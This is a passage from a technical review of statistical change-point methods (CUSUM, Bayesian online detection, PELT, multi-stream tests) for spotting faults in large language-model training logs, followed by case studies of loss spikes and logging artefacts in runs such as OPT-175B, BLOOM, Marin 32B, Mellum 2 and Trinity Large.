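| 0.5 | 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2,072 | 36.7 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,963 | 117.6 | 17.4 | 3.8 |

With $k = 0.5$, raising the threshold by one makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but delays detection of a one-sigma shift by only two readings. Among the last three rows, which have similar false-alarm rates, a smaller slack detects small shifts sooner but large ones later. Teams usually set the slack to half the size of the shift they most want to detect.

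### Bayesian online detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible time of the last change. They call the number of readings since that change the run length, $r$, which is unrelated to the average run length above. After each reading $x_t$, every hypothesis either grows by one reading or resets to zero:

$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r\,(1-H)$$

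$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r\,H$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the probability density of the new reading under hypothesis $r$, based only on earlier data since the supposed change. $H$ is the hazard, the chance of a change at each reading. Dividing by the total gives probabilities.

This example uses the same loss, with a hazard of 0.001, and assumes that the new level after a change could be anywhere within about 0.05 of the old one. With three consecutive readings of 2.030, the probability of a recent change rises from 0.1% to about 1.5% after the first, 50% after the second and 99% after the third.

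If the hazard is constant, the probability that $r_t$ is exactly zero equals $H$ whatever the data, because no reading has yet tested the hypothesis that a new run has just begun. An alarm should therefore use the total probability of all short run lengths, such as those below 20.

The method also takes more computation than CUSUM, because it updates every remaining hypothesis at every reading. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely hypotheses once their total probability falls below a limit such as $10^{-4}$. The work per reading is then roughly proportional to the typical time between changes. With 5,000 streams and 10,000 steps between changes, the method makes 50 million small updates per step, while a two-sided CUSUM makes 10,000.

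*Bagel* (2026) speeds up the calculation by merging hypotheses, and also covers changes in slope and in repeating cycles. In its test on records of language-model use (not training), changes estimated at time bins 400, 675 and 981 triggered alarms at bins 407, 953 and 1,001. The second change took 278 bins to detect, probably because it involved no clear shift in level.

### PELT

Offline methods look for the division into segments with the lowest total cost. For changes in the mean, the cost $C$ of a segment is the sum of squared distances from its own average. More segments always fit better, so each change adds a penalty $\beta$. The lowest cost up to reading $t$ is

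$$F(t) = \min_{s<t}\,\bigl[F(s) + C(y_{s+1:t}) + \beta\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the last reading before the latest change. Trying every $s$ for every $t$ takes time proportional to the square of the series' length. In 2012, Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published PELT, which stands for "pruned exact linear time". It permanently discards any $s$ for which $F(s) + C(y_{s+1:t})$ is already at least $F(t)$, because that $s$ can never become the best choice later. If changes keep occurring throughout the series, the time grows only in proportion to its length.

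A split counts as a change point only if it reduces the cost by more than the penalty. For the eight values of $z_t$ in the CUSUM example, splitting after reading 4 reduces the cost from 6.62 to 2.84, a drop of 3.78. A penalty of 3 would produce a change point there, but a common choice, twice the logarithm of the number of readings, is 4.16 and would produce none. A published change point is therefore hard to assess without knowing the penalty.

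### 2.5 billion chances for a false alarm

Logging 5,000 streams for 500,000 steps produces 2.5 billion readings. If an alarm goes off whenever a reading is more than five standard deviations above its stream's mean, Gaussian noise alone would cause about 700 false alarms, because it exceeds that threshold about once in 3.5 million readings. The number would double if the alarm also covered equally large drops.

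The count is much higher when the noise has heavy tails. If the noise followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the count would be about 1.7 million. One remedy is to cap every $z_t$ at 3 before adding it to a CUSUM, so that a single extreme reading can't trigger an alarm. The cap also hides brief spikes, so a team still needs a separate rule to catch them, such as the K2 Team's spike score.

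A textbook CUSUM threshold such as $h = 5$ would also fail at this scale, because the 5,000 streams together would raise more than five false alarms per step. Matching the five-sigma rule's false-alarm rate would take a threshold of about 13.2. The higher threshold slows detection, but CUSUM would still detect a lasting one-sigma rise after about 27 steps on average, compared with about 32,000 for the five-sigma rule.

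### How training logs differ from textbook data

These calculations assume independent readings around a constant level, which training logs rarely contain. The most obvious problem is a falling loss. If the loss drops by 0.01 standard deviations per step, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline and a threshold of 13.2 raises a false alarm within about 100 steps. PELT and Bayesian detection tend to split such a slope into a series of flat segments with spurious changes between them.

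The simplest remedy is to subtract a trend fitted to recent readings. The fit should leave out the very latest ones so that a new fault doesn't immediately become part of the baseline, though a fault that develops slowly enough will still be absorbed. Healthy control runs can provide a better baseline, but a team training its largest model has none. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small image encoders and subtracted the median change that control runs had shown at the same point in training. For one signal, this removed most of the false alarms without losing timely alarms.

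The spread of the readings changes as well. If the standard deviation falls from 0.020 to 0.005 but the monitor keeps using the old value, a rise of 0.020 counts as one standard deviation instead of four. Recomputing a robust measure of spread over a trailing window fixes this. Taking logarithms first also helps for norms and attention logits, whose fluctuations tend to grow with their size.

Neighbouring readings are often correlated, which can make harmless drifts look like lasting shifts. If each reading retains 90% of the previous reading's deviation from the mean, a sum over many steps fluctuates about 4.4 times as much as it would if the readings were independent. Averages over adjacent 100-step blocks have a correlation of only about 0.05, so a CUSUM can treat them as nearly independent. Smoothed curves are unsuitable because smoothing adds correlation. Li and colleagues smooth domain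 losses by keeping 99% of the old average at each step, which would raise this factor from 1 to about 14 even if the original readings were independent.

Many streams move together. A batch full of source code might shift 2,000 activation norms at once and produce 2,000 alarms for one event. Subtracting the median across similar streams, such as all the heads in a layer, removes the shared movement. The team then has to monitor the median separately, or a fault that affects the whole layer would go undetected.

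Handling planned changes takes more record-keeping than statistics. The monitor should have a list of every scheduled change in learning rate, batch size or data, and reset its sums and baselines at each one. If the batch size quadruples, for example, the sampling noise in a loss should halve, so the old spread is no longer valid. Held-out loss on fixed text can still be compared before and after a change of training data, and fixed upper limits on attention logits and activations can protect the run while the new baseline forms. After a rollback, the monitor should return to its state at the restored checkpoint.

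### When few or many streams change

Checking each stream separately wastes information when many streams shift slightly. Suppose all 5,000 streams rise by 0.2 standard deviations. No single stream looks unusual, but if their noise is independent, their average rises by 14 of its own standard deviations in one step. If the average correlation between streams is 0.01, it rises by only 2. Averaging works poorly when only one stream changes. If that stream shifts by five standard deviations and the noise is independent, the average moves by only 0.07 of its own standard deviations.

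Yao Xie and David Siegmund, in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection* (2013), combine the streams in a way that works between these extremes. For each candidate time of change, they calculate

$$\sum_n \ln\bigl(1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{U_n^2/2}\bigr)$$

where $U_n$ is the standardized rise in stream $n$ since that time (zero if it fell) and $p_0$ is a guess at the share of streams affected. With $p_0 = 0.001$, a stream with $U_n = 2$ adds only 0.006 to the total, but one with $U_n = 6$ adds 11. Weak readings contribute almost nothing, so the noise of thousands of unaffected streams doesn't bury a few strong ones.

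In *High-Dimensional, Multiscale Online Changepoint Detection* (2022), Yudong Chen, Tengyao Wang and Richard Samworth develop a method that doesn't require guessing what share of streams will change. It tests each stream for shifts of several sizes, then combines the results in ways suited to both few and many affected streams. Memory and computation per reading don't grow as the run gets longer, but they grow roughly with the square of the number of streams. With 5,000 streams, the method needs 25 million entries, so a team might apply it to groups of streams instead.

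Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts those up to the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. With 5,000 streams and $q = 0.1$, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00002 if only one stream has changed. A team that gets p-values by comparing a stream with 200 of its own healthy periods can't go below about 0.005. It would have to pool healthy periods from many similar streams.

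False alarms accumulate when the procedure is repeated every 1,000 steps. Even if nothing ever changes, each of the 500 tests can have a 10% chance of a false alarm, or about 50 in total. Online versions therefore share an error allowance across tests. In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008, each test uses up part of the allowance and each discovery restores some, so the monitor becomes stricter after a long stretch without discoveries. The error guarantees depend on valid p-values, and the versions that allow arbitrary dependence between tests are less sensitive.

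### Tests on training runs

No team appears to have published a case of using CUSUM, Bayesian change-point detection or PELT to monitor losses or activations during a large pretraining run. Public accounts describe simpler rules, such as the two loss limits in the K2 Team's monitor. According to *K2-V2*, the lower limit excludes single-step jumps and the higher one excludes high but stable plateaus.

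Change-point detection is used in production to monitor hardware. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent ran for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. It tracks how long each training iteration takes and narrows the source of a slowdown to a few GPUs. In one job on 4,096 GPUs, such slowdowns had wasted about 7% of the computation. Iteration time is much easier to monitor for changes than loss because it should stay nearly constant while the workload does.

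The results for training signals are less encouraging. In nine of Kakati's ten standard runs, the image encoder abruptly lost part of what it had learned about its inputs, while the training loss kept falling and the effective rank rose. Kakati tested CUSUM and two related methods on many signals. Even the best pairings of method and signal, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the start of a decline in only 9 of 26 cases. With the loss as the signal, the most was 4. One of the best pairings also raised alarms in 2 of the 13 runs without a decline, and others did so in 5 to 7. These were small image models, but the difficulty is general, because no detector can reliably catch a fault from a signal that doesn't respond to it or that changes as if training were going well.

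In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed logs from 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, including many from reinforcement learning. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, the best monitor, a set of decision trees using statistics of the curves, caught 41% of the failures in advance. Language models that also read each run's settings and code did no better, catching 36%. One rule caught more, but it used the same quantity that had been used to label 38 of the runs as failures. The logs often held only a few ordinary curves, so monitors might catch more failures with richer telemetry.

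### Change points in saved checkpoints

Researchers have also applied offline methods to checkpoints to find when a language model changed during training. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each of 67 grammatical categories, they tracked the gap between the model's perplexities on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They dated the change in that gap with two methods, one they call CUSUM and one from the software library ruptures.

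The two methods often disagreed about when a shift occurred. For nine categories in which the model came to prefer the grammatical sentences only late, CUSUM placed the shift at step 20,367 on average, and ruptures placed it at step 6,994. For verbs like "break", which can mean causing a change, CUSUM placed it at step 30,000 and ruptures at step 8,200.

Both sets of dates have problems. The CUSUM method here picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the average gap before and after it, rather than using Page's running sum. It doesn't allow for how many checkpoints each average contains. With 40 equally noisy checkpoints, the difference is more than twice as noisy for a split after the second checkpoint as for one in the middle, so the method tends to pick dates near the ends. The standard offline version corrects for this by multiplying the difference by $\sqrt{t(T-t)/T}$,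 where $t$ of the $T$ checkpoints come before the split.

The change points that ruptures found for all 67 categories fall on five steps: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750. The library's default setting considers only every fifth reading as a possible change point, which probably explains the pattern. Manna and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for a critical phase that ends around steps 5,000–7,000, but some of the agreement between categories may come from the coarse grid. The learning rate was also still rising throughout the period they analysed, which was shorter than the planned warmup of 32,000 steps.

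Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, applied PELT to 19 checkpoints each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The index measures how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer to the next. PELT found a change at step 256 in the smaller model, where the average index rose from 39.57 to 66.02, and none in the larger one.

This change point depends heavily on one value, an index of nearly 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely artefact of the curve fitting. Without that checkpoint, the average after the change would be about 40, almost the same as before. Repeating the analysis without that value, or with medians, would show whether any change remains.

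The spacing of the checkpoints limits both studies. Rahbar's checkpoints are at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, roughly doubling up to 143,000. PELT treats them as equally spaced, so the nine checkpoints from the first 128 steps make up nearly half the series but cover less than 0.1% of training. A change dated to step 256 happened between steps 128 and 256, while one dated to step 32,000 could have happened anywhere in the preceding 16,000 steps.

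Rahbar also required at least three checkpoints per segment. The last three checkpoints are at steps 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000, so PELT couldn't place a change in the final 78% of training. Researchers who date a change from checkpoints should therefore also report the interval between the checkpoints on either side of it. For Pythia, anyone can narrow a late interval by testing the intermediate checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart.

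### From raw logs to a ranked list

The following procedure combines these methods for a run with 5,000 streams and 500,000 steps. Its settings are untested starting points. Suppose the largest attention logit in one head has been steady at about 20 and starts to double every 5,000 steps.

1. **Prepare the streams.** Store raw values, token counts and the list of planned changes. Take logarithms of norms and attention logits. Average each stream over blocks of 100 steps, which leaves 25 million readings. A separate rule checks every step for spikes.

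2. **Remove expected movement.** Fit a straight line to blocks 21–220 before the current one, extend it to the present and subtract it. Then subtract the median across similar streams and keep that median as an additional stream. Until enough blocks are available, rely on fixed limits.

3. **Standardize.** Divide by a robust estimate of the recent spread and cap the result at 3 in either direction. In the example, the logarithm of the logit rises by 0.014 per block. If its normal spread is 0.05, the standardized value rises by 0.28 per block.

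4. **Run CUSUM in both directions.** With $k = 0.5$, a budget of ten false alarms for the whole run gives a textbook threshold of about 13.6. Ignoring noise, the example passes it after 12 blocks, or 1,200 steps, when the logit has grown by only 18%.

5. **Correct the threshold.** Replay healthy stretches of the log at several lower thresholds and count the alarms. If they become rarer more slowly than the textbook rate of 2.7 times per unit, raise the threshold. Errors in the fitted baselines make this likely.

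6. **Merge alarms into events.** Group alarms from related streams whose estimated starts lie within 2,000 steps of each other. For each stream, the start is the block after its sum was last zero.

7. **Check the cause.** Compare each event with the list of planned changes. Then run the same fixed text through checkpoints from before and after it. For a suspected hardware error, repeat the step, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) recommends. It also suggests testing the gradients after the GPUs have combined them, so that thousands of devices don't raise separate false alarms.

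8. **Rank the events.** Put those that persist on fixed text first, and order them by the time left before they could do damage. Use the height of the CUSUM only to break ties, because a harmless change in the data can produce a very high one.

The result might look like this:

| Rank | Event | Highest CUSUM | Check on fixed text | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention logit growing in one head | 15 | Persists | Investigate now; about 31,000 steps until it reaches 1,800 |
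| 2 | Held-out loss on code up by 0.02 | 22 | Persists | Inspect recent code data and test coding tasks |
| 3 | 340 activation norms up together | 60 | Disappears | Inspect the data loader |
| 4 | Gradient norm down by half | 85 | Not needed | Record only; the batch size changed at that step |

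## What do the public records of large runs show?

Engineers on large runs have used fewer signals and simpler rules than that procedure assumes. Several teams have published records of what they saw and did, covering much larger networks than most controlled experiments do. But a team with a single run can rarely test its explanation for a failure.

### Kinds of record

Engineers write a logbook during a run, so it records what they believed before they knew the outcome. But they tend to write most when something goes wrong. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), part of an online guide by the engineer Stas Bekman, lists public records of this kind for only six projects, all from 2021 to 2023.

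A dashboard shows the logged curves, including the uneventful stretches, but not why anyone changed a setting. Retrospectives and technical reports explain the changes, but people write them knowing how the run ended, and usually with a finished model to present. Abandoned runs may get a paragraph or no mention.

Marin publishes more than most projects. Its list of experiments links to discussions, dashboards and one-line conclusions, including some for experiments that had little effect. Three trials of high-quality data, for example, ended with the conclusion "No major improvement compared to control."

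### OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the team's development notes, including the full 114-page logbook. Hardware caused much of the trouble during the run. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, count at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures in two months and estimate more than 70 automatic restarts. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, the job was running only 52–59% of the time.

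The loss also diverged repeatedly. Around these divergences, the activation norm of the final layer spiked and the loss scale fell to zero. The loss scale was necessary because the model's weights were in fp16, whose smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The program multiplies the loss by this scale before computing gradients, so that small gradients don't round to zero, and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If a gradient exceeds fp16's maximum of 65,504, the program skips the step and lowers the scale, typically by half. A scale of 65,536 takes 17 halvings to fall below 1, and by then gradients have overflowed even without amplification.

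After a divergence, the team lowered the learning rate and used both signals to choose an earlier checkpoint to restart from. It chose one where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activation norms fell instead of growing without limit. Training could then continue, but this remedy changed the weights and the learning rate together. Zhang and colleagues report only a correlation between the signals and the divergences, and they give no lead time for either signal.

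Other remedies had mixed results. Plain gradient descent soon stopped making progress, and resetting the loss scale recovered only some of the diverging runs. A newer version of the training software reduced the pressure on activation norms, so the software may have been part of the problem. Zhang's team had also removed parts of the training data before the main run, partly because those parts caused spikes in the gradient norm of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

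The loss scale has since become less useful for monitoring. Many recent runs use bf16, whose wider range makes loss scaling unnecessary.

### BLOOM

BigScience, a research collaboration, began training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, in March 2022. During the run, BigScience (2022) directed readers to a public dashboard and intermediate checkpoints. It also published an account of the engineering problems it had faced during preparation.

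The main run went smoothly. ML Engineering's *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* describes a single loss spike, which recovered within 200 steps. Earlier trial runs of a 104-billion-weight model had serious trouble. Some attempts diverged after a spike and others without one, and each restart made only a little progress. According to ML Engineering's *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, one obstacle was the software's default spread of 0.02 for the initial weights, and the trials couldn't get past the first few thousand steps until the team found that this was far too large.

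Bekman suspects fp16 and poor data were the main remaining causes. For BLOOM, the team switched to bf16, cleaned the data much more thoroughly and normalized the embeddings. It made all three changes at once, so the successful run doesn't show which of them mattered.

ML Engineering attributes most spikes to pockets of bad data, but notes that the batch just before a spike often looks normal because the problem began many steps earlier. That delay suggests that the network's state matters as well as the batch. The K2-Horizon runs support this, since models trained on the same batches had very different numbers of spikes.

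Logging the loss separately for each dataset can help distinguish a fault in the weights from a problem in the data. The team training IDEFICS-80B, a model for images and text, did this for two datasets. Sometimes both losses spiked together, which suggests a fault in the weights, and sometimes only one did, which makes a data problem more likely. A spike in only one loss isn't conclusive, because a fault in the weights could also damage a skill that only one dataset requires.

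### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Marin has published a retrospective on its 32B run and a separate report on the loss spikes and the attempts to stop them. The team reused most of its 8B recipe, without QK-norm, and trained on about 34 million tokens per step. Neither the 8B run nor a 70B trial had been unstable, so size alone doesn't explain the spikes.

#### Spikes for 70,000 steps

The loss spiked often but recovered quickly. Outside engineers disagreed about whether the spikes were dangerous, and the model was outperforming earlier models trained with the same compute. So the team continued training, logged more signals and tried to suppress the spikes.

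The gradient norm was usually about 0.2, and much higher values often came before a spike. Around step 56,400, the team lowered the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2, but the spikes continued. The new limit was close to the usual norm, so many ordinary gradients were probably clipped as well.

The team also noticed that jumps in the update norm always came before jumps in the gradient norm. This order fits the mechanism Bai and colleagues describe, in which Adam makes the steps too large and the gradient then grows. But the Marin team doesn't report how many steps separated the jumps, or how many update-norm jumps weren't followed by a loss spike, so the signal may have raised many false alarms even if it preceded every spike.

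From step 72,233, the program shortened any update whose norm was more than two standard deviations above its average over the last 128 steps. Another rule skipped outlying updates altogether. If the norms followed a normal distribution, a limit of two standard deviations would affect about 1 in 44 healthy steps. These measures may have made the spikes smaller but didn't stop them. The Marin team also accidentally switched update clipping off from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which cut its first test short. They suspect this contributed to the worse instability that followed.

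#### The spike that didn't recover

Eventually, the loss did not return to its earlier level after a spike. That spike was tiny, so an alarm based on height would have ranked it below many harmless spikes. Comparing the median loss well before and well after each spike would have been a better test.

The team tried several ways to rescue the run, starting from the checkpoint at step 80,000. Skipping the problematic step didn't help. They then rebuilt the optimizer's state and restored the history of update norms, so that clipping would have a valid limit from the start. This stabilized the gradients for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned.

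The Marin team also switched to the Muon optimizer. The loss was lower at first, but the team attributes this to the part of the optimizer that still used Adam, which was warming up. The Muon run spiked slightly later than the original, and its loss eventually began to climb.

Finally, the team added QK-norm to the same checkpoint and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped because the network had to adjust to the new calculation. The network caught up after 6.5 billion tokens (about 200 steps) according to the spike report, or 10 billion (about 300 steps) according to the retrospective. There were no more spikes in the remaining 80,000 steps before the final learning-rate decay.

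This is good evidence that QK-norm solved the problem. The failed attempts show that restarting from that checkpoint was not enough, and 80,000 steps without a spike is too long to be luck. But the evidence doesn't show where the fault began. Marin concludes that the instability started in attention, but in Xie and colleagues' experiments, QK-norm also prevented collapses that started with faulty gradients in the feed-forward blocks. Attention logits from the first 80,000 steps would have helped settle this, but neither of Marin's accounts includes them.

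#### A shift in training loss

A different problem appeared during the final decay. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the held-out loss didn't change. The planned data mixture hadn't changed either. The team suspected its shuffling method, which chose the text at position $x$ in the training order by calculating

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the dataset, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed. If $a$ and $N$ have no common factor, every item appears exactly once. But a small $a$ keeps neighbouring items close together. With a million items and $a = 7$, for example, the first 8,192 draws would come from less than 6% of the dataset. If the files were not already in random order, training could move from one kind of text to another.

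Marin restarted the decay from step 160,000 with a Feistel shuffle, which splits each position's binary digits into two halves and mixes them repeatedly. The shift disappeared and held-out losses improved. The team had also replaced some of the mathematics data, and it added more Python code at about step 174,000, so the rerun didn't isolate the effect of the shuffle. A poor shuffle is still the most likely explanation for the shift.

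The team could test this more directly by using a single checkpoint to score texts from before and after the shift, because the formula determines which texts the program used at each step. If the difference in loss remained, the data would be responsible.

The model from the abandoned decay also scored misleadingly low on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. The team had accidentally trained it on the test questions, which would normally raise the score. But the training copies lacked the calculation tags that the standard test uses, and the model had apparently learned to give those tags a very low probability. With differently formatted prompts, its performance looked much more reasonable.

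### Three artefacts in Mellum 2

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that the software company JetBrains trained on 10.6 trillion tokens. The model has 12 billion weights and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. The team traced several unusual changes in its logs to the data or the software.

#### Repetitive sequences

Two loss spikes at the very start of training came from sequences with very few different tokens, including some that repeated one token 8,192 times. The team then filtered out any sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens, or 1% of its length.

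Kojic and colleagues write in one passage that these sequences cause loss spikes and in another that they cause periodic drops. Both are possible. A trained network predicts a repeated token easily, so the loss on that batch falls. But if a network has barely begun to learn, thousands of similar gradients may change its weights too much and make it worse at predicting ordinary text. The earlier experiments with noisy data fit this explanation of the spikes, because noise made from only five tokens did the most damage.

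#### Sixteen dips per phase

The training loss also dipped briefly at regular intervals, 16 times in each of the three training phases. Each phase used 16 similar blocks of data, and the team had sorted the sequences within each block by a hash, a number calculated from their tokens. Some long documents contained many identical stretches of 8,192 tokens. These had identical hashes, so the sorting put them next to each other, at about the same position in every block.

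Anyone with the log could check this explanation. The phases differ in length, so if it is correct, the dips should be roughly 11,500 steps apart in the first phase, 5,200 in the second and 3,100 in the third. A fault in the network would not be expected to produce that pattern. The team found no measurable effect on training and left the duplicates in place, because removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult.

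#### A better score from fewer GPUs

About halfway through training, the load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use of the experts, dropped noticeably because the team had just moved from 32 nodes (groups of eight GPUs) to 16. The drop could be mistaken for an improvement in the router.

A common form of the penalty is

$$N \sum_i f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is its average routing probability. Consider two experts and two micro-batches. The first micro-batch is code and sends 75% of its tokens to one expert, and the second is prose and sends 75% to the other. If the probabilities match these shares, the penalty is 1.25 for each micro-batch separately, although the experts receive equal numbers of tokens overall.

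The Mellum 2 software used a running average of the shares, which it reset after every step. In this example, the penalty would still be 1.25 for the first micro-batch but 1 for the second, when the average shares are equal. With half as many GPUs and the same batch size, each GPU processed 16 micro-batches per step instead of 8. The running average therefore covered more micro-batches and came closer to the true balance, and the reported loss fell.

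Kojic and colleagues based this explanation on how the software works. Running one checkpoint on the same batch, once with each number of GPUs, would confirm it.

Later, while training the model on longer texts, the team took a fall in the same signal, the load-balancing loss, as evidence that the router was still adapting. The loss kept falling after scores on a long-text benchmark had almost stopped improving, at about 30 billion tokens. The team extended this stage to 117 billion tokens so that the router could finish adapting. The scores rose by only about one more percentage point, so although the router may well have changed, its continued adaptation was a poor guide to how much the model would improve.

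### Trinity Large

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights that completed training on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The loss curve is unsmoothed, which makes this easier to believe, but it covers only the completed run, and several earlier attempts had failed.

In those attempts, the experts' loads were roughly balanced at first. MaxVio, the measure of load imbalance, then climbed suddenly as some experts collapsed, while the loss and the benchmark scores stopped improving. The loss didn't spike, so a spike detector would have missed the failure. MaxVio was the clearest signal, but Sirovatka and colleagues don't report that it changed before the experts began to collapse.

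Lowering the learning rate, changing the weight decay and making normalization less sensitive to rounding each helped for a while. The team was short of time, so it then made six changes at once, including a new load-balancing method, more layers without experts, and bf16 in place of 8-bit arithmetic. MaxVio stopped diverging after these changes, but the team didn't test them separately, so nobody knows which were necessary.

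One of the six changes was a z-loss, but a programming error set its weight to zero. The team noticed the error before any visible failure because the logs showed the largest output logit growing steadily. They switched the z-loss on during the run, with a coefficient of only $10^{-6}$ because larger values destabilized the network, and the growth levelled off. The run might have finished safely without the z-loss.

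#### Uneven batches

Sirovatka's team also worried that long documents made up too much of each batch. To measure this, they took the highest loss among the micro-batches and subtracted the average. If four micro-batches have losses of 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0, the result is 0.8. In small experiments, this measure correlated strongly with instability in the gradient norm.

The remedy was a buffer that holds thousands of documents and fills each sequence with pieces from randomly chosen ones. In a small experiment, it reduced the measure by 46% and lowered the kurtosis of the gradient norm from 187 to 14.6, so extreme norms became much rarer. Much of the noise had therefore come from how the program arranged the text. Without the buffer, the batch had to be seven times as large to make the measure equally low.

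The team added the buffer to the main run at the start of the last phase. The measure fell by a factor of 4.2, and the step-to-step variance of the loss fell by a factor of 2.4. The data mixture changed at the same point, which may explain part of these drops.

### Checkpoints from OLMo and K2

Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, used saved checkpoints to measure weights and activations in OLMo 7B 0724, an open model whose training had been unstable. Typical values shrank during training, while a few outliers grew, especially in the early layers. Ten activations in the embedding layer ended up outside the initial range, but no layer beyond layer 12 had more than one.

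Both changes could cause instability. Gradients passing back through normalization grow as the vector shrinks, so a vector one tenth as large produces gradients ten times as large. Outliers can also increase rounding errors. But Merrill doesn't compare the timing of these changes with that of the instability, or compare the model with a stable one, and presents the connection only as a possibility.

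Teams rarely publish checkpoints from a run's failed branches, but LLM360 did so for K2, a different model from Moonshot's Kimi K2. *K2 Spike 2* describes two major loss spikes. The first lasted about 34 checkpoints and the second about eight. After the first spike, the team restarted from the last checkpoint before it, and training returned to normal until the second spike.

The team released each checkpoint from a spike along with the corresponding normal one. Researchers can therefore compare the two on held-out text, look for changes in attention logits and activations, and check whether any of those changes began before the spike.

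### The episodes side by side

| Episode | Signal | Apparent meaning | Established cause | Confirmation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B divergences | Loss scale fell and final activation norm spiked | Numerical instability | None | Lower learning rate and restart helped | Not reported |
| 104B trials before BLOOM | Loss diverged repeatedly | Unstable recipe | Initial weights too large; other causes uncertain | Smaller initial weights got past the first obstacle | None reported |
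| Marin 32B spikes | Update norm, then gradient norm, then loss | Brief, harmless spikes | Instability that QK-norm prevents; origin unknown | No spikes for 80,000 steps after the change | Update norm moved first; interval not reported |
| Marin 32B shift | Training loss moved, held-out loss didn't | Change in data | Probably poor shuffling | Disappeared with a new shuffle and changed data | Not applicable |
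| Mellum 2 early spikes | Loss jumped | Unstable start | Repetitive sequences | Traced to the data | None |
| Mellum 2 dips | Loss fell 16 times per phase | Sudden improvement | Duplicate text | Position of duplicates in each data block | Not applicable |
| Mellum 2 balancing loss | Fell after a move to fewer GPUs | Better router | Change in how the software averaged loads | Analysis of the software | Not applicable |
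| Trinity Large, early attempts | MaxVio climbed and loss stopped falling | Failing router | Experts collapsed; origin unknown | Stopped after six simultaneous changes | None reported |
| Trinity Large, final run | Largest output logit kept growing | Drift in the output layer | Z-loss inactive because of a bug | Growth levelled off with z-loss on | No failure followed |
| OLMo 7B 0724 | Typical values shrank and outliers grew | Possible source of instability | None | None | Unknown |

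The artefacts have more precise explanations than most of the faults because a team can inspect a data file or a line of code without repeating the run. Finding the origin of a fault usually requires a second run that differs from the first in only one respect. Marin had such a pair of runs when it tested the z-loss in its 8B model, but few teams can afford a second run at the largest scales.

### How the records can mislead

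Written accounts concentrate on failures, which makes warning signals look more reliable than they are. Suppose a run has 30 loss spikes, each preceded by a jump in the update norm, and the norm jumps another 270 times without a spike following. An account that describes only the spikes would show a warning before every one, although 90% of the jumps were false alarms.

Reports on finished models can have the opposite bias. In the summary of their Trinity Large report, Sirovatka and colleagues mention the absence of loss spikes but not the failed attempts. They refer to those attempts briefly when they explain their load-balancing method, and describe them in detail only near the end. A reader comparing stability across models would need to know whether each team counted its discarded runs.

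The signals a team chooses to log also affect which ones get credit for revealing problems. OPT's engineers could watch the loss scale only because they were training in fp16. Marin added instrumentation after the spikes had become worrying, when it was too late to plan a comparison with the healthy start of the run. The Trinity Large team tracked MaxVio but doesn't report the ratios of expert activation norms that exposed hidden failures in Step 3.5 Flash. Those ratios might have changed before MaxVio did, or not changed at all.

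Explanations can also become more confident after the outcome is known. In its spike report, Marin wrote "I dunno why" about the loss that failed to recover. In the retrospective, it attributed the instability to attention, but the only new evidence was that QK-norm worked. The last remedy a team tries will often seem to reveal the cause, because the team stops looking once training recovers.

Raw logs can correct some of these biases if they include periods when training went normally. With Marin's logs, for example, a researcher could set a threshold for the update norm using the first 40,000 steps, then apply it to the next 40,000. This would show how many loss spikes the threshold predicted, how many steps in advance, and how many false alarms it produced.
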